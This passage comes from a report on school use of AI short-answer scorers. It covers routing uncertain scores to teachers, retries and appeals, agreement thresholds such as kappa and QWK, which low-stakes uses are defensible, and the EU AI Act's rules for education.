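The rule works if the machine's errors fall among the answers it gives a middle score. Suppose another machine gives a 1 to half of the answers that deserve a 0 and half of those that deserve a 2, and gets only four of the others wrong. It also makes 34 errors, and sending the answers it scored 1 to a teacher removes 30 of them. But it gave a 1 to 66 answers, so the teacher has to mark two-thirds of the total. A school can tell which kind of machine it has from a table of the human and machine scores in its local check.

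Routing by score works better when one kind of error matters most. Rescoring all the 2s removes every false pass. *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam* (2025) describes a system that instead sends every score below a threshold to a person, because earlier studies had found AI graders more likely to fail correct work than to pass incorrect work. The system accepts higher scores only if they pass a separate risk check.

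### Comments instead of scores

A program can also show students a comment without a score. The abstract of the Massachusetts study by Tian and colleagues reports "strong acceptance" of written feedback among teachers and students, and scepticism about numerical scores, but the evidence for this is thin. The study itself analysed only the agreement of scores. It bases the claim about teachers on the earlier study of 19 teachers and presents no data on students' preferences.

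Comments are easier for students to check than scores, because a student can compare "you haven't said why the particles slow down" with the answer, while 1 out of 2 doesn't show what was missing. But a comment can contain the same error as a score. In the roller-coaster study, students did not correct most of the ideas they were wrongly credited with, even though the chart gave no grade.

Teachers can limit errors in automated feedback by writing the comments themselves. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (Orgill, Rice and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Zhao, Silva and Poulsen of a grader for mathematical proofs. A GPT model only identified the part of the rubric that a student had missed, and the program then displayed a comment that a person had written in advance. Students with access to the grader scored 11% better on their proofs than students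 without it, though only about half said they were satisfied and it had helped them. For a science question with two or three rubric elements, a teacher would need only a few such comments.

### Retries and human review

If the scorer wrongly fails a good answer, the student can reword it and try again. Azad, Chen and colleagues tested this in autumn 2019 with another grader of plain-English code descriptions, in a course with about 600 students (*Strategies for Deploying Unreliable AI Graders in High-Transparency High-Stakes Exams*). The description question was one of 24 on an exam worth 10% of the final grade. The grader was trained on 500–600 labelled answers per question and was 89% accurate. Its agreement with the final human scores (kappa) was 0.74, compared with 0.83 between the two human scorers.

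Students had three attempts for full credit and saw the correct answers only at the end. When the grader wrongly rejected a correct first answer, the student always got credit by the third attempt, and 73% of these students needed only one retry. But among students who never wrote a correct answer, the share with credit also rose, from 14.9% after one attempt to 32.9% after three. Many of them changed the meaning of their answer each time, which Azad and colleagues call "shots in the dark". The researchers would now allow two attempts and deduct 10–30% for credit earned on the second. They also suggest that a single attempt with a more lenient pass mark might work better.

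The same course allowed unlimited homework attempts with no penalty, so a false fail only delayed the points. This suits low-stakes practice, but a student who gets a false pass has no reason to try again.

After seeing the correct answers, students could also ask for a human to review their exam score. Of the 203 students whom the automated grader had failed, 69 appealed, and four of these had written a correct answer. Three of the 134 who did not appeal had also written one. Reviewing the appeals took about 17 readings for each error found, and reviewing all 203 answers would have taken 29 per error. The difference in error rates between the two groups was not statistically significant, and Azad and colleagues conclude that students can't reliably tell when they have been wrongly failed. They call relying on appeals inequitable because it rewards "noisier" students. Appeals might find more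 errors where students get only one attempt, since retries had already removed most of the false fails.

Appeals also tend to reveal only scores that are too low. *AI-assisted grading and personalized feedback in large political science classes* reports that students could request a human regrade of any short answer, but no student requested one to correct a score that was too high. The teacher therefore has to look for false passes, for example by reading a few passed answers at random.

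### Telling students how the scorer works

Orgill and colleagues ran a randomised trial of a notice explaining how a GPT-4 grader worked. All 155 programming students in the trial practised with the grader, and 81 read the notice first. They read that researchers had checked the grader on real student answers, that it graded overall meaning, not keywords, and that it was about as accurate as a person. The notice included advice to reword an answer if the grader failed it, and to make larger changes if it failed again. A short quiz tested their understanding. Each question also showed the grader's measured accuracy and the number of answers used to measure it.

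On a scale from −2 to 2, these students rated the grader's accuracy at 0.90 on average, compared with 0.59 in the control group (p = 0.03). They were no more willing to have it grade their exams (0.78 against 0.84). The survey compared the groups on nine questions, so a single result with a p-value of 0.03 could be due to chance.

The trial didn't test whether students became better at spotting wrong marks, so their higher trust may not be an improvement. The notice prepared them for false fails but gave no specific advice about false passes, which students rarely notice. A notice for science students should state that the scorer sometimes passes wrong answers and that they should compare a passed answer with the model answer. It should also state how uncertain the scorer's accuracy is. The team aimed to validate the grader on at least 20 answers per question, and a measured accuracy of 80%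 on 20 answers is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 58% to 92%.

### Monitoring after deployment

With selective scoring, a teacher who reads only the answers the machine passes on never sees the mistakes it makes with high confidence, so spot checks need a random sample of the scores it kept. If ten sampled scores are all correct, the error rate could still be as high as 26%, but if a hundred are all correct, that limit falls to 3%. Students can also write answers to mislead a scorer, so the sample should include some answers that received full marks.

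When the school reruns its original sample after a model update, it needs to look only at the scores that changed. Suppose that 12 of 100 scores change, and that nine of those were right before the update and three are right after it. This is only weak evidence of a decline, because two equally accurate versions would produce a split at least this uneven about 15% of the time. A split of ten to two would be stronger evidence, because they would produce one at least that uneven only about 4% of the time.

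An update can also make the old confidence threshold unsuitable, because models use the confidence scale so differently. An easy warning sign is a change in the share of answers sent to a teacher. If it jumps from 20% to 50%, or drops to 2%, the school needs to reset the threshold. The school should also count the answers that come back without a score, because somebody has to find and mark them by hand, as Tian and colleagues note.

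### Teacher time

The estimates below are for one question answered by five classes of 30. They use the rate of 23 seconds per answer from Henkel and colleagues. At that rate, marking all 150 answers takes about 58 minutes. Burleigh's annotators were much faster, with a median of 4.1 seconds for each yes-or-no decision. The times for writing comments and a notice are rough guesses.

| Safeguard | Teacher's work | Time |
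|---|---|---|
| Setting a confidence threshold | Score 100 answers | 38 minutes, repeated when the model changes its use of confidence |
| Passing on the least certain 15% | Rescore about 23 answers | 9 minutes |
| Passing on the least certain 40% | Rescore 60 answers | 23 minutes |
| Passing on the middle scores, if they make up 36% | Rescore 54 answers | 21 minutes |
| Prewritten comments | Write one for each rubric element | 10 minutes, once |
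| Retries | None | None |
| Review on request, at the exam study's rate of appeals | Rescore about 17 answers | 7 minutes |
| Notice to students | Write it and answer questions | 10 minutes, once |
| Random check of kept scores | Score ten answers from each class | 19 minutes |
| Comparison after a model update | Run the old sample again | A few minutes, with no new scoring |

Sending 40% of the answers to a teacher and checking ten of the automated scores that are kept from each class takes 42 minutes, compared with 58 for marking every answer, not counting any time spent on the threshold. Selective scoring therefore makes sense only for questions that teachers share or reuse, because the same labelling then serves many more answers and teachers can check a smaller share of them.

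## Deciding which low-stakes uses are defensible

A school that has checked a scorer locally and set up some safeguards still has to decide whether it is good enough for a particular use. Researchers usually decide this by comparing an agreement statistic with a threshold, but the common thresholds come from quite different settings and were not chosen for uses such as planning a teacher's next lesson.

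### Where the thresholds come from

The most lenient threshold in this literature is a Cohen's kappa of about 0.4. Wu and colleagues used it to judge their zero-shot scorer and cited a 2020 review of machine learning in science assessment. They don't explain why they chose 0.4 rather than 0.3 or 0.6. The threshold may actually come from a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, in which 0.4 separates "fair" from "moderate" agreement.

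Landis and Koch wanted labels for an example in which two neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis. They called their divisions arbitrary, but researchers in many fields now use them. A University of York statistics page, *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, sets them beside a later version by Altman:

| Label for a kappa of | 0 to 0.2 | up to 0.4 | up to 0.6 | up to 0.8 | up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
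| Landis and Koch | Slight | Fair | Moderate | Substantial | Almost perfect |
| Altman | Poor | Fair | Moderate | Good | Very good |

The same page warns that what counts as good agreement depends on the use.

Liu, Brew and colleagues (2014), in *Automated Scoring of Constructed-Response Science Items*, tested an older scoring program on four middle-school science questions. They chose the Landis and Koch bands over a stricter rule, partly because their questions were for low-stakes use. But they applied the bands to quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which is often well above the unweighted kappa for the same scores. They also called the top two bands "good" and "very good", which are Altman's labels.

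The stricter rule comes from Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*. As Liu and colleagues summarise it, it has three parts:

- The QWK between machine and human scores should be at least 0.70.
- It should be no more than 0.10 below the QWK between two people.
- The machine's average score should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average.

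Casabianca and colleagues explain that the first part uses 0.70 because a correlation of that size squares to 0.49, so the machine's scores account for about half the variance in the human scores. Half is still a somewhat arbitrary cutoff, and a machine that barely passes leaves the other half unexplained. The second part is stricter on some questions. Two people agreed at a QWK of 0.96 on ASAP-SAS question 6, so a machine would need 0.86 there. On question 4, where people reached only 0.74, a machine would pass with 0.70.

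Williamson and colleagues wrote these guidelines for high-stakes tests in which automated scoring complements human scoring. There is reason to relax them for a teacher's automated scorer, which informs much smaller decisions, but also reason to tighten them, because it may work without a human score alongside its own. Their abstract lists the fit between the scoring capability and the purpose of the assessment before agreement with human scores, but other papers repeat the agreement threshold instead, and not always accurately. Tian and colleagues describe 0.70 as generally acceptable in one passage and cite the same framework for a threshold of 0.80 in another.

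### Why a kappa of 0.5 can't fail a QWK rule

The invented table of 100 answers has a kappa of 0.49 and a QWK of 0.68. The relationship between the two depends on the size of the errors, so a kappa of 0.5 does not always correspond to a QWK of about 0.7. The rows below describe three machines that each misscore 34 of 100 answers on a scale of 0–2. In the first and last rows, both the teacher and the machine give 30 zeros, 40 ones and 30 twos.

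| The 34 errors | Kappa | QWK |
|---|---|---|
| All one point wide | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| 32 one point wide, 2 two points wide (the invented table) | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| All two points wide | 0.48 | −0.13 |

The first machine passes the 0.70 rule and the last does worse than chance, yet their kappas are identical. A paper that reports only a kappa of 0.5 on a three-level scale therefore gives no way to tell whether the scorer would meet the rule. (For right-or-wrong scoring the two statistics are the same, so a kappa of 0.5 does fall short of 0.70.)

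Merging score levels can also change whether a scorer meets a given threshold. Another York page, *Measurement in Health and Disease*, explains that kappa tends to rise when the merged levels are neighbours on an ordered scale. If the teacher only wants to know whether an answer earned any credit, all the levels that earn credit can be merged, which raises the kappa for the invented table from 0.49 to 0.60.

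### How much precision a decision needs

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), published jointly by three American professional associations, call for more precise scores when a decision has more serious consequences, especially if the decision is hard to reverse. Less precision may be enough if other information will confirm the decision or if people can easily correct a mistake.

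*Developing the theory of formative assessment* (Black and Wiliam, 2009) defines practice as formative to the extent that teachers or students use evidence of learning to make decisions likely to be better, or better founded, than those they would have made without it. By that definition, a mediocre scorer can be useful if the teacher would otherwise guess, while a teacher who has already read the answers may gain nothing even from a fairly good one.

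A small calculation shows why no threshold can settle the matter. Suppose a teacher gives extra help to every student the machine scored 0. Let p be the share of those students who really need it, B the benefit to a student who does, and C the cost to one who doesn't. Helping them does more good than harm when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (B + C)

In the invented table, the machine gave 31 students a 0 and 22 of them deserved it, so p is 0.71. A ten-minute review wastes a little time for a student who doesn't need it. If that harm is a fifth of the benefit to a student who does, the review is defensible when p exceeds 0.17. A term in a slower group might harm a misplaced student three times as much as it helps one who belongs there, and then p would have to exceed 0.75. Under these assumptions, a p of 0.71 is high enough for the review but too low for the slower group,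 although the scores and their kappa are the same for both uses.

The costs in the formula are the teacher's judgement, and the formula leaves out the eight students who deserved a 0 but got more. It also shows that the argument for the scorer is weak here. Thirty per cent of these students need the review, which is already above the 0.17 threshold, so the review would be worth giving to the whole class, and the scorer only saves time.

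### Three positions on low-stakes use

Wu and colleagues (2023) took the most permissive position by suggesting low-stakes formative use for a scorer that missed their own 0.4 threshold on two of three questions. The case for their view is stronger now that GPT-5-mini comes close to a QWK of 0.70 with only a rubric. A teacher can also correct a misjudged lesson plan the next day, and many students would otherwise wait much longer for a response to their written work.

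*Learning to Love Edge Cases in Formative Math Assessment* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) adds the argument that if software can mark open questions accurately, teachers may set more of them and rely less on multiple choice. Its data come from Rori, a free mathematics tutor on WhatsApp. Henkel was a consultant to the organisation that runs Rori, and Horne-Robinson was an employee.

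Tian and colleagues would let teachers use the scores for feedback and for a first look at students' work, but want teachers to keep final authority over any official score. Although their results were much better, they still concluded that exact agreement was too low for the models to grade alone. Liu and colleagues reached a similar view in 2014 with a program that took a team of seven people eight months to set up for four questions.

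The best argument for this position is that a teacher knows things the prompt doesn't contain, such as which phrase the class picked up from yesterday's demonstration. But a teacher who checks every score saves hardly any marking time, and one who sees the machine's score first may simply accept it.

In 2024, Chamieh and colleagues saw no basis for any use, which was reasonable given GPT-4's very low agreement on ASAP-SAS in their tests. Newer models have made that evidence outdated. Hardy made a more durable argument in 2026, that agreement varies too much between questions for a good average to be much of a guide to the next one. Hardy therefore wants compelling evidence for any product that claims to assess learning on teacher- or AI-written questions, especially if it reports student or group scores to teachers.

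The models in Hardy's data are old, but newer ones can be just as uneven, as Claude Opus 4.5 was on the two biology questions. Hardy is right that an untested scorer shouldn't determine what happens to an individual student. Requiring such testing seems too strict for a class summary that a teacher can check against ten answers in a few minutes. None of these studies compared one classroom use with another, so their conclusions about "formative" or "low-stakes" use cover decisions with very different consequences.

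### Practice, class summaries and sorting

Automated comments on practice answers are the easiest use to defend, provided the student can try again. The student gets a comment, compares the comment with a model answer and can write a second version, and nobody records the result. A retry repairs most false fails (correct answers marked wrong) but no false passes (wrong answers marked correct), so the tool has to show the model answer whatever the comment was.

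Marking errors can harm students even in low-stakes use. One Rori student gave correct answers in an unexpected format, and the software marked them wrong. The student gave up on the lesson, met the same problem in another and soon left that too. Once the questions were less ambiguous about format, the student started finishing lessons. Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues can only presume that the marking led the student to quit, but allowing retries doesn't help students who quit before using them.

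A class summary affects no one student directly, and averaging removes much of the random error. In the invented table, the machine's average is 1.02 and the teacher's is 1.00, although 34 students have the wrong score. The machine gave 18 of them too much and 16 too little, and the errors nearly cancel. In general, the expected squared error of a class average is

b² + s² / n

where b is the machine's average leniency, s is the spread of its errors around that average and n is the number of students. Here b is 0.02 and s is 0.63. For a class of 30, the random part comes to 0.63/√30, or about 0.12, so the machine's average will usually be within about 0.23 of the teacher's. That is close enough to show that a question went badly. It isn't close enough to choose between two questions with averages of 0.8 and 1.0.

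Averaging over more students reduces the second term but not the first. Suppose a model that scores too leniently gives an extra point to 30 of the 70 students in a group of 100 who deserve a 0 or a 1. The average rises from 1.00 to 1.30, and the same rate of error would make it 0.30 too high in a class of 30 or a district of 30,000. A summary based on a model that rarely gives zeros would hide the students the teacher needs to know about. A teacher who relied on Claude Opus 4.5's inflated scores for the weakest anaemia answers would have moved on. Reading ten randomly chosen answers before planning the lesson would have exposed the problem.

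Comparing two classes is safer if automated scoring inflates both classes' scores by the same amount, because the inflation then cancels out. The errors won't cancel if one class has many more students whose phrasing the system scores less accurately.

In sorting, the machine arranges the answers into piles and the teacher reads them. If the teacher reads every pile, sorting errors do almost no harm, and similar answers are quicker to compare side by side. But the teacher may be tempted to read only the bottom pile, which has 31 answers in the invented table. The teacher will then notice the nine that deserved a higher score, but will miss the eight answers that belonged in the bottom pile and were placed in a higher one. Sorting is therefore defensible for setting the reading order, but much less so for deciding whose answers to skip.

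### Groups, remedial work and homework credit

When scores are used to assign students to groups, each wrong score directly affects a student. If every student with a 0 in the invented table were given remedial work, nine of those 31 students wouldn't need it, and eight of the 30 who did need it would miss out.

Using several questions helps if the scorer's errors are independent. Suppose the teacher sets three questions of this kind, each student deserves the same score on all three, and remedial work requires a machine score of 0 on at least two. With independent errors, the number of students wrongly sent to remedial work falls from nine to about four, and the number missed falls from eight to about five. But the errors may well not be independent. If the scorer misreads one student's way of writing, it will probably misread all three answers, and the extra questions will only make the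 wrong decision look better supported.

Casabianca and colleagues measured how the length of a test changes the effect of scoring errors on students' results. They added noise to the automated scores for one two-point writing question on an English language test until the PRMSE fell from 0.99 to 0.46. On the full 43-point test, 96.8% of 11,532 students were still placed in the same one of four performance levels as with human scoring. On a shortened 23-point version, 90.0% were. Scoring errors matter far more in a classroom quiz of three short answers, because the machine awards every point.

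The study of Rori shows how errors on single questions can change a judgement of mastery. Its dataset has about 53,000 answers from 2,508 students, mostly in West Africa, in lessons of ten questions. The researchers estimated mastery with Bayesian knowledge tracing, a common method in tutoring software, which updates the probability L that a student knows a skill after every answer:

after a right answer: L′ = L(1 − s) / [L(1 − s) + (1 − L)g]

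after a wrong answer: L′ = Ls / [Ls + (1 − L)(1 − g)]

Here s is the chance that a student who knows the skill answers incorrectly, and g is the chance that a student who doesn't know it guesses correctly. The study set both at 0.299. After each update, the method allows a 5% chance that a student who didn't know the skill has just learned it. The estimated chance that the student knows the skill starts at 0.40, and the student counts as having mastered the lesson if it ends at 0.90 or more.

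Three right answers bring the estimate to 0.91, just enough for the student to count as having mastered the lesson. If the software wrongly fails the third answer, the estimate is 0.66 and the student doesn't count as having mastered it. If a student gives six right answers and the software wrongly fails the sixth, the estimate is 0.97 and the student still passes. One real student's estimate was 0.91 with human marking and 0.13 with the simplest automated marking, which is what the formula gives when the software marks all three right answers wrong.

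According to the paper's abstract, the existing marking software was right on 98.7% of answers but misjudged the mastery of 6.9% of students (165 of 2,388). Adding a language model that reasoned step by step raised accuracy to 99.9% and cut the misjudged share to 2.6% (61 students). The accuracy and mastery figures may not match exactly. The 6.9% comes from simple text matching, according to the methods section, and 99.9% accuracy would leave only about 50 wrong marks, fewer than the 61 misjudged students. It is still believable that a small share of wrong marks leads to a larger share of misjudged students, because each student gives many answers and one wrong mark is enough to misjudge a student whose estimated mastery is near the cut-off.

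The errors were also concentrated among students who were slow to adopt the expected format and in lessons with several correct forms of an answer, such as equivalent fractions. Text matching credited one student with no mastered lessons, while human marking put the student's estimated mastery above 0.90 for every lesson they had completed. These were mathematics answers, marked far more accurately than the answers in any of the science studies. A science scorer that disagrees with the teacher on a third of answers shouldn't place students in groups by itself.

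Homework credit comes last because it feeds into a grade. Suppose homework makes up 20% of the year's grade and consists of 100 two-point questions. If the machine's errors are random and as large as in the invented table, they will typically shift a student's final grade by about 0.6 points out of 100. If the scorer deducts an average of 0.3 points per question for a student's clumsy phrasing, that student's final grade falls by three points, which can easily be the difference between two grades. If homework made up 1% of the grade, the same bias would lower the final grade by 0.15 points.

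Teachers can avoid the problem by giving credit for a serious attempt and using the scores only to decide what to discuss. This also removes students' incentive to tailor their answers to the automated scorer.

### What makes a use defensible

Four conditions follow from these cases. Somebody must be able to reverse the consequences of a wrong score. The person who acts on the score should have other evidence about the student or class. Someone who can recognise errors should be able to see them. Finally, the scorer must improve on what would happen without it, and teachers would seldom mark every answer carefully overnight.

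| Use | Reversible? | Other evidence? | Errors visible? | What would happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice comments with retry | Yes | The model answer | False fails mostly, false passes rarely | The student gets a model answer alone |
| Class summary | Yes, in the next lesson | Class discussion, a few answers read at random | Yes, if the teacher reads some | The teacher guesses, or skims a few answers |
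| Sorting for a teacher to read | Yes | The answers themselves | Yes, in the piles the teacher reads | The teacher reads them in any order |
| Groups or remedial work | Within days if the teacher reviews the groups, otherwise hardly | Earlier work, the teacher's knowledge of the student | Poorly, especially for students left out | The teacher decides from earlier work |
| Homework credit | In principle, if the student appeals | Usually none for that answer | Only losses, and only to some students | Credit for completion, or a teacher's marks |

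The first three uses can meet all the conditions with current models, provided that someone has checked the scorer on the question. Practice comments may not meet the last condition, because no one has shown that they teach more than a model answer would. Using scores to group students is defensible only when the teacher makes the decision, treats the score as one of several considerations, and reviews the groups within a week or two. Automated homework credit is defensible only when it counts for very little, and then there is little reason to automate it.

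### How scores drift into grades

A use that meets these conditions at the start of term can fail them later without anyone deciding to raise the stakes. For example, a teacher who is short of marks at the end of term might average the practice scores stored by the software into a participation grade. When a parent asks for evidence, that average might go into a report, which the next teacher then uses to form groups.

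The handbook *Educational Measurement* (2026) describes consequential uses of assessment as decisions that can each have a highly significant impact and are often difficult to reverse, such as admission, promotion or graduation. Gradual drift in how scores are used can do similar damage through small steps, none of which looks important enough to justify a new check. It is unclear how often this happens in schools, because the studies of short answer scoring measure agreement at the time of scoring and don't track how the scores are used later.

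Schools can make it harder for practice scores to be used for other purposes. They can give comments without numbers, which are difficult to average. If they do give scores, they can keep them out of the gradebook, delete them when the unit ends, and write down what they are for. Anyone who wants the scores for another purpose then has to ask, and the school should repeat the local check against a stricter standard at that point.

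### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) can treat both formative and summative scoring as high-risk. Under education, its list of high-risk uses in Annex III has an entry for systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process". That wording covers a scorer that chooses a student's next exercise, even if no grade depends on it. Separate entries cover systems that determine admission or assess the level of education a person should receive, so automated placement in a slower track could fall under more than one entry.

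Article 6(3) provides exceptions. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. It must also meet at least one of these conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
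- It performs a task that only prepares for an assessment.

The Act's introductory text illustrates the third condition with a system that checks afterwards whether a teacher has departed from their usual grading pattern. Sorting answers for a teacher who then reads and scores them all might count as preparation. A program that scores answers and sends the results straight to students is harder to fit into any of the four conditions, however low the stakes. The exceptions never apply to a system that profiles people, and software that builds up an estimate of each student's mastery could well count as profiling.

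The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, document it, design it for human oversight and state its accuracy in the instructions for use. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no minimum kappa or QWK. A school that uses the system has to follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent people and tell students when it helps make decisions about them. A school that turns a general chatbot into a scorer could also take on the provider's duties, because under Article 25, anyone who gives an existing system a new high-risk purpose counts as its provider.

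These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including education (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Until then, a European school that wants to know how accurate its scorer is will have to ask the supplier or measure the accuracy itself.
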